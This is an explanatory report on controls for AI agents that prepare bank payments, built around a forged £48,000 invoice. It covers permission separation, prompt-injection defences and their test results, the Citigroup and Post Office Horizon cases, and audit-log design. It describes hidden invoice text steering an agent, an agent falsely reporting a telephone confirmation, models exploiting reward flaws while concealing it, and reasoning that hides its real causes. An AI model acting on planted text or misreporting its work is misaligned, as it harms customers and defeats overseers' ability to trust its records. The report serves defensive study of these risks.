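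| Payments agent | Confirmed payee record, amount | Prepare a payment order | Change payees or release payments |
| Releasing employee | Order, date of the last payee change | Release the payment | Change payees or prepare payments |

The systems write the log themselves, and none of the four identities can edit it. A forged invoice that fools the intake agent now produces only a proposal, and the payee clerk calls the firm before anything changes. A single agent with all these rights could be fooled once, then change the payee and release the payment.

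Splitting the job among several agents does not limit what each one can do if they share a login, because that login needs the combined rights of all of them. Payment systems usually enforce maker-checker by comparing the login that prepared an order with the one that approved it. With a shared login the two always match, so the system will reject every order, and the bank may be tempted to exempt the login from the rule to get payments moving again.

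Agents with separate logins can still share a model. If two agents each missed one forged invoice in 100 and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss the same invoice only once in 10,000. If they run on the same model and read the same invoice, that rate could stay close to one in 100. The bank would then have little more protection than one agent provides, even though its access records would show two parties.

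Giving the second agent different information is a better safeguard than giving it a different name. In the table, the payments agent never sees the email or the invoice, so text planted in them cannot reach it directly. The bank still has to watch what passes between the agents, because even a payment reference is free text that could carry an instruction. Hempel and colleagues suggest passing outside material only as restricted types of data, such as numbers and dates, though they expect this to reduce the risk but not remove it.

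The rule must also hold over time. An agent that can change payee details only in the morning and release payments only in the afternoon never holds both rights at once, but it can still complete the fraud. Kodathala concedes that a gateway that judges each call separately can miss a harmful sequence of permitted calls. The payment system could prevent this fraud by refusing any release from an identity that has recently changed the payee's details.

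### Choosing actions before reading the invoice

Some researchers have tried to stop planted text from influencing which actions the agent chooses. The simplest method is the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024. The model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside material, and loses access to the rest. An agent that has to summarise a bank statement, for example, would have no tool for sending money. The filter cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. This is a problem when the agent has to pay an invoice, because it needs the payment tool.

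CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on Willison's idea of using two language models, one to plan and one to read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains this idea in detail. Given the request "pay the December bill", the planning model writes a short program without access to the bill. The program opens the file, uses the reading model to extract the amount and account number, and sends the payment. The reading model receives the bill but has no tools and can only return values, so an instruction hidden in the bill cannot add a step to the program.

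It can still change the values, for instance by supplying the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and checks the labels before any sensitive action. A policy might forbid payments to an account number that came from an untrusted file. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, the attack needs a step that the planned program would never contain. Separating the two models is generally enough to stop those attacks. In the other 47, the plan already includes the steps the attacker needs, so stopping the attack depends on the labels.

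When CaMeL was rerun with its policies switched on, every attack failed in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 67% to 71% with the policies off. The policies blocked many legitimate tasks because the user had asked the agent to act on something in a file.

Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which allows exceptions. While planning, before it reads anything from outside, the model can mark particular data as acceptable for a particular use. These exceptions appear in the program, where an auditor can find them. Randori completed 75% of the tasks with its best models and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers encountered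 the same case in their own evaluation and considered it outside the threats their system was meant to handle.

A bank cannot set that case aside so easily, because it includes forged invoices. Provenance labels can show that the new account number came from an email, but not whether the supplier changed banks.

### What the restrictions cost in completed work

An obvious objection is that an agent with narrow rights is useless. If it has to stop whenever it meets a new payee, the bank may as well leave the work to a clerk. The test results give the objection some support:

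| Restriction | Test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | *The Same Zero*, banking, DeepSeek-chat | 86.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Known-payee list | Kodathala, banking, two models | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Hempel and colleagues, all workplaces, GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Holding doubtful actions for a decision | Hempel and colleagues, all workplaces, GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 85.1% | 2.7% |
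| Refusing all doubtful actions | Hempel and colleagues, all workplaces, GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 42.7% | About the same as holding |

The known-payee list lost 20 percentage points because it blocked one genuine payment to a new payee. Real customers often pay new suppliers, and they would soon complain if a bank refused every such payment.

The best reply is in the last two rows. Hempel and colleagues built a monitor that applies fixed rules to each action and sets aside those the rules cannot settle, while the agent keeps working. The monitor applies file changes to a temporary copy. If a message needs no immediate answer, the monitor holds it and returns a stand-in reply. A decision-maker later reviews what the agent has done and releases or discards the held actions. In runs without an attack, fixed rules approved 83% of actions, and the decision-maker wrongly refused only one of the rest.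 Banks could use their existing payment queues for this kind of hold.

Holding actions has weaknesses too. In these tests, another language model judged the held actions, and it had to read some of the untrusted text to do so. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases with an older agent model, mainly where the user had left the decision to a document. In longer, open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent, because later steps often depended on actions still on hold. A person could make the decisions instead, but the bank would have to find the staff and give them enough information to approve individual payments properly.

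Permissions also block much less useful work when a bank gives each agent a narrower job. AgentDojo tests general assistants that must handle whatever a user asks, while BNY's payment agent repairs addresses and doesn't need to pay new suppliers. Vague tasks also help attackers. On the banking suite, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases when users' requests were the most open-ended, and in 13.9% when users fully specified the task.

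It is still hard to safely automate work in which a document from outside determines who gets paid, and banks should be willing to give up full automation there. The intake agent can still read the timber supplier's invoice, find the customer's record and draft the payee change, so the clerk only has to make one telephone call.

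## Citigroup's mistaken payments and what a second approver catches

Banks that let AI agents prepare payments count on an employee to catch the agents' mistakes. Banks used second approvers long before they had agents. Two errors at Citigroup, neither involving an agent, show how several people can approve a payment that none of them meant to send.

### Three approvals for Revlon's lenders

In 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main subsidiary, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August some lenders were swapping their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest that had built up. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, and perhaps the only one, was to enter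 the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction. The maker, who worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, entered the payment. The checker, a Wipro team manager, reviewed it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval.

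Flexcube sent payments out of the bank unless the user overrode that default. The trial judge found that the manual told users to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker filled in only "principal". The entry looked right to the checker and the senior manager because they too believed one field was enough. Flexcube then warned that money would leave the bank, but gave no amount. The team expected the interest to leave, so the warning seemed normal.

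Citibank sent Revlon's lenders nearly $900 million of its own money and noticed the mistake the next day. Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so full repayment was a windfall for the lenders. Those who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but fund managers acting for the others refused to return the rest, which was more than $500 million.

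In February 2021 the trial court let the fund managers keep the money, under a New York rule that can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022, after two years of litigation, because the loan was not due for another three years when Citibank made the payment and the fund managers had notice of the mistake.

### Fifteen zeros

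The second error was larger but did less damage. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), in the Financial Times, describes it based on an internal account and people familiar with the event. In March 2024 a sanctions filter stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't.

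A second official checked the entry and also missed the problem. In April Citigroup credited the customer with $81 trillion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the entry posted, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later.

No money left the bank. Citigroup told Fortune (2025) that it could not have executed an $81 trillion payment and that other controls would have stopped the funds from leaving. That is easy to believe of a sum larger than the value of the whole US stock market, but smaller errors are more worrying. Gandel and Franklin found that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes a wrong amount but recovers the funds. Banks need not report near misses to regulators, so nobody has complete figures for the industry.

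### What the approvers lacked

The three people who approved the Revlon payment looked at the same entry and misunderstood it in the same way, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection. The employee who found the $81 trillion error was looking at account balances instead of the payment screen.

Independent information was available in the Revlon case too. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so comparing the incoming money with the outgoing payment would have revealed a gap of about $894 million. The original orders for the Brazilian payments stated the $280. A conventional program could have made both comparisons.

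The screens also hid important information, such as the amount, which would have made Flexcube's warning much more useful. The law firm Linklaters describes a third Citigroup error with a similar origin. In May 2022 a trader typed the value of an intended trade into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. Automated systems blocked most of it, but manual controls missed the rest, and $1.4 billion went through before the trader cancelled the order about ten minutes later.

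It is less clear that a shortage of time caused these errors. The Revlon team received its go-ahead at 4:54 in the afternoon for a transaction due that day or the next, so time pressure may have contributed. But the $81 trillion entry wasn't processed until the next morning, and nobody used the extra hours to check it again.

An approver also needs the power to refuse. Nobody tried to refuse in the Revlon case, so it offers little evidence on this point. But if rejections lead to coaching, as some did at BNY, and approvals have no consequences, reviewers have a reason to approve.

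### How well people check an AI system's work

Recent experiments suggest that people miss many of an AI system's errors without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made automatic checks fail in two, and had a "silent" fault that passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

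They fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks in which they fixed the fault took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others, though some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair. Experienced programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did not.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a visible fault, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is a bad sign for payment approval, because if 1% of an agent's payments are wrong, the approver sees about 99 correct ones for every wrong one.

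Other experiments tested whether people know when to disregard an AI system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong. In a larger experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the professionals were just as likely to follow a system programmed to be fair as one that was not.

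Better displays may not be enough to stop reviewers from missing errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in three user studies that people missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps. They then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate overall.

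None of these experiments tested trained payment staff, who may do better on familiar work. The experiments still suggest that a bank should measure how many errors its approvers catch instead of assuming they catch most.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an agent prepares 2,000 payments a day and employees spend two minutes checking each. The checking takes about 67 hours, a full day's work for nine or ten people. If 1% of the payments are wrong and the checkers miss 10% of those, two of the 20 bad payments get through each day.

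This assumes that the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the maker's. Now suppose the checker shares half the maker's blind spots, as when both misread the same kind of invoice. Ten of the 20 bad payments fall within the shared blind spots, and the checker passes all ten. The checker misses 10% of the other ten, which is one more, so 11 get through:

bad payments that pass = bad payments × (share in common blind spots + remaining share × miss rate)

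20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 11

A third approver with the same blind spots would take another 67 hours a day and stop roughly one more bad payment. The ten shared errors would still pass, along with about 0.1 of the others. If the two approvers shared a quarter of their blind spots instead of half, the number of bad payments that get through would fall from 11 to 6.5 without a third approver. At Citibank, all three approvers shared the relevant blind spot.

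### Four ways to combine people and agents

The table compares four arrangements using the same 2,000 payments. Its figures illustrate how the assumptions work and do not predict any bank's results.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Staff time on checks per day | Bad payments that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prepares, human approves | Human misses 10% | 67 hours | 2 |
| Agent prepares, human approves | Human misses 61%, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues | 67 hours | 12 |
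| Human prepares, agent checks | Agent flags 80% of errors, 80% of flags are real, staff correct 80% of the real ones | 40 minutes | 7 |
| Agent prepares, another agent checks | Checker misses 10% and shares half the maker's blind spots | None | 11 |
| Human reviews a 5% sample | Human misses 10% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 |

When an agent prepares a payment and a human approves it, the main danger is that the human agrees without checking. The approver should see the original email and invoice as well as the finished order. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent never fully completed a task when its human reviewer saw only the visible output, because many different internal faults can produce the same output. Likewise, a genuine invoice and a forged one can lead to identical-looking payment orders. The bank could also make approvers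 enter key details themselves before seeing the agent's version, such as the account number that the customer gave by telephone.

Reversing the roles makes better use of the agent, which can compare the 1,900th payment with its source as carefully as the first. An agent with access to the original orders could have caught the extra zeros on Citigroup's back-up screen. The 80% rates in the table come from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food assistance. At those rates, the agent raises 20 flags a day, 16 of them for real errors, and staff correct about 13 of those errors. The agent must be able to hold a flagged payment until someone resolves the flag, because staff can click past a warning.

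An agent that checks another agent takes no staff time, but its errors may coincide with the first agent's. Using a model from a different supplier should help, but the two would still not be independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The nearest direct evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), in which a human and several AI agents ran three experiments together. Between 40% and 55% of the corrections involved more than one agent. The human caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in the three experiments, but often noticed results that made no scientific sense, whereas the agents tended to find problems in code and logs. These percentages can cover only the errors that someone eventually found, so they don't show how many the whole team missed.

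Reviewing a sample stops few bad payments. A 5% sample contains one bad payment a day on average, and the other 19 go out unreviewed. Sampling is useful for measuring the error rate and finding kinds of error that nobody told the agent to look for. In the food assistance simulation, human review of flagged cases alone brought between 17 and 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to between 24 and 27.

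### Where to put the gates

A bank can save its approvers' attention for the payments where a mistake would cost most. A gate is a rule that holds a payment until a person approves it. The obvious gates depend on the amount, whether the payee is new and whether the bank can get the money back. One calculation can combine all three:

smallest amount worth reviewing = cost of review ÷ (chance of error × share of errors caught × share of money lost for good)

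Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes and staff time costs £40 an hour, so each review costs £13.33. Reviewers catch 90% of errors. Errors affect 1% of payments to established payees and 5% of payments to payees who are new or whose details recently changed. The bank loses the full amount of a wrong payment that is final, but only 10% of one that can be recalled.

| Payee | Final payment | Recallable payment |
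|---|---|---|
| Established | About £1,500 | About £15,000 |
| New or recently changed | About £300 | About £3,000 |

For a final payment to an established payee, for example, the threshold is £13.33 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 × 1) = £1,481. The £48,000 payment to the timber supplier is also final, but it goes to an account whose details have just changed, so the threshold is £300, which the payment far exceeds.

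The calculation includes only the money lost, not the harm to customers, some of whom can't spare £300 for a week. A bank would therefore want lower thresholds for some accounts. Like payment limits, the thresholds should apply to each payee's daily total. Changes to payee details involve no amount, so they need a separate gate. The bank should also set a ceiling that no approver can waive, and enforce it through the agent's and the approver's permissions.

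Payments below the thresholds can go out with a human on the loop. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, describes this as active monitoring with the authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for AI.) In practice, a person can intervene only while the payment can still be stopped or reversed. Ninety minutes was soon enough to reverse an entry between two of Citigroup's own ledgers, but it would be too late for an instant payment to a fraudster.

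A more accurate agent does not necessarily need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For a bank making 2,000 payments a day, the difference would be 192 reviews a day. Before buying an agent, a bank should ask both how often the agent is right and how well it identifies its own doubtful cases.

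### Should a person approve every consequential action?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a strong case for human oversight while an agent works, because the agent's mistakes can be costly or irreversible, reviewers cannot reliably detect them from the finished output, and developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions it might take. In a bank, this reasoning favours human approval of every consequential action. Approval also limits how fast payments go out, even if the approver's judgement is poor. Someone who spends two minutes on each payment can release only 30 an hour, so a malfunctioning agent cannot send thousands before anyone notices.

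Critics answer that approval on that scale becomes a formality. In February, Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that firms were finding this in practice. According to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that a bank retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. The FSB has since identified six forms of human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields, and direct approval of every decision is one of them. Approval that is only a formality can also do harm, because managers may relax other controls and then blame an employee who had two minutes to find the error.

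Supporters of universal approval can reply that banks should improve poor review by hiring more approvers, giving them more time and fixing the screens. Citigroup's errors support fixing the screens, since a warning that stated the amount might well have stopped the Revlon payment. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested is less encouraging, but it reorganised a complicated record, whereas Flexcube's warning simply omitted the amount.

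The critics have the better argument about routine payments that a bank can recall. Checking all 2,000 payments for two minutes each takes 67 hours, while checking the riskiest 100 for 20 minutes each takes 33 hours and leaves time to call the customer. The case for human approval is much stronger for payments to new payees that the bank cannot recall, provided that the approver calls the customer and learns something the agent did not know. Matt Pearce of the payments company i2c expects people to keep reviewing high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years, according to PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026).

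A bank can use tests rather than a forecast to decide when to remove a gate. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to test the screeners. A bank could similarly put fake bad payments into its approval queue and block them from being sent. The results would show how many errors people and checking agents catch, and how many they both miss. The fakes might also keep approvers alert, though the bank would have to use them often if the effect fades as quickly as it did in the programming experiment.

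## The Post Office Horizon case and the records an agent must leave

Some wrong payments will get past every approver, and the bank must then find out who caused them. For years, the UK's Post Office wrongly blamed the people who ran its branches for shortfalls in their accounts, and it prosecuted many of them using records from its accounting system, Horizon. Horizon contained no AI, but its records did not always show who had made an entry, and an agent's records could have the same weakness.

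### What the High Court found

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run Post Office branches. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which the IT company Fujitsu built and maintained. The Post Office made them repay shortfalls in those accounts. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, ruled that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the original version, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust.

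His *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) goes through the bugs one at a time. In one 2015 case, a Scottish branch transferred £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving a false discrepancy of £24,000. An agent that repeats a slow tool call could produce the same kind of error.

The Post Office had long denied that anyone outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. Fraser found Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, some of these entries looked as if the subpostmaster had made them. Fujitsu's witnesses at first said inserted entries would carry a distinctive counter number. They changed their evidence after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described how support staff had worked.

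Fujitsu also kept a detailed audit store, but the Post Office did not always request the data. Its contract covered a limited number of requests a year, and investigators often relied on simpler reports. In 2012 the connection at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, failed while a customer was paying a telephone bill of about £76. Horizon automatically reversed the payment, but the simpler report suggested that the subpostmaster had done it. Only the fuller data showed that Horizon had. The following year, a Post Office analyst warned that colleagues could misread the same kind of data in prosecutions.

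### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until about 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office wanted the rule removed because prosecutions could fail if its technical requirements were not met. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section.

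A defendant then had to point to some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon was reliable. Most of that evidence was in systems that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

The presumption was only part of the cause. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the records. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. A different rule on evidence would have made those failures harder to hide but would not have prevented them.

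Reform has been slow. The government asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE, in its briefing on the *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), supported an amendment to set admissibility requirements for computer evidence. The House of Lords debated a revised version on 10 March, but its sponsor withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules and the guidance for prosecutors.

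The main argument for keeping the presumption is that computers are everywhere, and trials would slow down if someone had to prove that every phone bill and till receipt was reliable. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, replied that France, Germany and India are stricter and their criminal courts still function.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee did not list computer evidence on its June agenda, and the amendments it made on 29 June left the parts on hearsay and expert evidence unchanged. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is common law too, so new rules might make parties disclose more about their systems while leaving the presumption in place.

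A dispute between a bank and its customer would normally go to a civil court. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that Parliament repealed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. UK payment rules also generally require the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. A bank would therefore be unwise to rely on a court assuming that its computer records are correct. Baroness Kidron raised the harder practical problem in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), asking how people can contest an error without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

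### What the record must contain

The Horizon case suggests a test for an agent's audit trail, the record from which a third party can establish who did what, when and on whose authority. An outsider must be able to distinguish the agent's acts from the customer's and from an employee's, without relying on the bank's explanation. The outsider might be an auditor, an ombudsman or the customer's own expert. The following fields would make that possible:

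| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The individual agent's login, and any person's login | A shared login makes different parties' acts look the same |
| Authority | The delegated token, with its limits and expiry | Shows whom the agent was working for and what it was allowed to do |
| Instructions | The task and the exact version of the standing instructions | Separates a bad order from a bad response to a good one |
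| Model version | The model, its settings and the version of the surrounding software | An update can change behaviour overnight |
| Data read | The exact content sent to the model | A printed invoice would omit white text |
| Tool calls | Each tool's name and all the inputs, including failed calls | "Payee updated" does not reveal the old or new account number |
| Policy checks | The rule, its version, the facts it used and its decision | A check may have passed because somebody gave it a false fact |
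| Approver | Who approved, what the screen displayed and for how long | Shows what the person could have known |
| Time | A synchronised clock and a sequence number | Establishes order, and a gap reveals a missing record |
| Result | The reply from the system that acted | The agent may report success when the call failed |

The systems that receive the agent's requests should write these records, because an agent can write a false account of its own work. The payment system can record which login sent an order, and the telephone system can record whether anyone made a call. A shared case number lets an investigator link their entries. Retrieving the records must also be cheap, or staff will settle disputes using the summary, as they did at the Post Office.

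### Why a rerun may not match

Investigators of a conventional program can often rerun it with the same inputs and reproduce the error. This may not work with an agent, even when the bank sets the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while eight gave it as "New York City".

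The answers differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens have almost the same probability, that difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then builds on a different token. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the change raised processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

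A bank that rents a model usually cannot make this change itself. The supplier may also have retired the model by the time a customer complains, and the databases the agent consulted will have changed. The bank can deal with the changed databases by saving every reply the agent received from a tool and supplying those replies again in the rerun. But if the agent requests something in the rerun that it did not request originally, the bank will have no saved reply to supply.

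Reruns are still useful as experiments. An investigator could run the £48,000 case 100 times with the invoice's hidden text and 100 times without it. If the agent skipped the telephone call in 70 runs with the text and two without, the text would be a likely cause. But only the original record can establish what happened on the day.

### Whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not explain why they acted. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting which answer was correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7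 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

The researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let a model earn a high score without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Tests that use deliberate hints may make unfaithful reasoning look worse than it is in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way at a rate of 13%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so at a rate of only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did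 badly on the test with hints, so a bank would learn little from a single "faithfulness score".

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when they need to write it down to solve the problem. That is encouraging for complicated investigations, but less so for the invoice, because an agent can skip a telephone call without a long calculation. Its written reasoning might therefore leave out the real reason it skipped the call.

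These tests used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may behave differently. Banks should keep the agent's reasoning where the supplier provides it, since it can reveal a mistake or an intention to break a rule. Some suppliers provide only a summary. An investigator should treat either the full reasoning or the summary as a lead to check against the tool calls.

### Protecting the log, and deleting from it

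A log is tamper-evident if an outsider can detect that someone has altered it. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does. Each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of record 6 = hash(record 6 + fingerprint of record 5)

If someone later changes the account number in record 6, that record's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the bank should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside the administrator's control, such as an external auditor. Anyone can then compare that copy with the one in the log.

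A chain of fingerprints protects records only after the system has written them. If Horizon attributed a Fujitsu entry to a subpostmaster, even a perfect chain would have preserved the wrong name. The fingerprints also cannot reveal an action that the system never recorded, which is another reason to compare logs from several systems.

A complete record contains a lot of personal data. The email about the timber supplier might mention an employee's illness, and the agent might have opened the records of another customer with a similar name. European and UK data protection law requires firms to delete personal data when they no longer need it. Firms may keep data for legal duties and claims, but this does not justify keeping everything forever.

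Deleting a record would break the chain, so the bank can keep the fingerprints in the log and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key to the contents and the chain stays intact. Short items can be worked out from their fingerprints. A UK account number has eight digits, so a computer could quickly hash all 100 million possibilities to find the match. Adding a long random number to each item before hashing prevents this, as long as the bank destroys the random number along with the key. Passwords and working tokens should never enter the log, since a thief could use them.

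### How long to keep the records

No single law sets a retention period for all agents' records. The periods depend on the activity, and several of the clearest rules cover only part of what a bank does:

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | At least six months |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' ledgers and daily transaction records | Six years |
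| SEC, Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' business communications and order records | Three years |
| US Regulation E | Evidence that a firm followed the rules on consumers' electronic transfers | Two years |

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. They will cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but an agent that only handles payments is probably outside the high-risk category. Six months would also be too short for many disputes, because UK customers can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment and usually have six years to sue for breach of contract.

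The SEC's rule applies to broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for clients or themselves. Many large banks own one. The rule lets broker-dealers store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep a time-stamped audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original record after a change. Where applicable, the trail must identify the individual who made the change. An agent is not an individual, so a cautious firm would record both the agent and the person it was working for.

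The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents may act beyond their user's authority and that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decisions. Its advice on generative AI included keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. These suggestions do not create new rules.

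Regulation E also limits how long an investigation can take. If a US consumer reports an error within 60 days of the statement, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money within those ten days, and up to 90 days for some transfers, including those that start abroad. If the bank finds no error, it must explain why in writing, and the customer can ask for the documents it relied on. A bank that needs three weeks to retrieve an agent's logs would miss the ten-business-day deadline, and logs that only an engineer can read would be of little use to the customer.

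### The £48,000 payment as a dispute

Suppose the bank had let one agent handle every step of the building firm's request except the release of the payment, which an employee approved. Three weeks later the timber supplier asks for its money, and the building firm tells the bank that it never requested a new account number. A complaints handler reads in the case file that the firm confirmed the change by telephone. If the handler stops there, the bank will reject the complaint on the evidence of a note that its own agent wrote.

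The fuller records, with invented times and names, might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Email system | Message from the firm's usual address, with an invoice | The mailbox sent it, but an intruder may have written it |
| 10:02:40 | Identity system | Token for invoice agent 12, working for clerk 41 | The agent had the clerk's authority to change payees and prepare payments |
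| 10:02:58 | Agent software | Standing instructions, model version and full invoice text, including a hidden line that the client has confirmed the details | The model received text that staff could not see |
| 10:03:20 | Receiving bank | Name check: "close match" | The agent had a warning |
| 10:03:41 | Policy check | Telephone confirmation: "yes", supplied by agent 12 | The check accepted the agent's unsupported answer |
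| 10:03:42 | Customer database | Agent 12 replaces the old account number with the new one | Neither the firm nor the clerk made the change |
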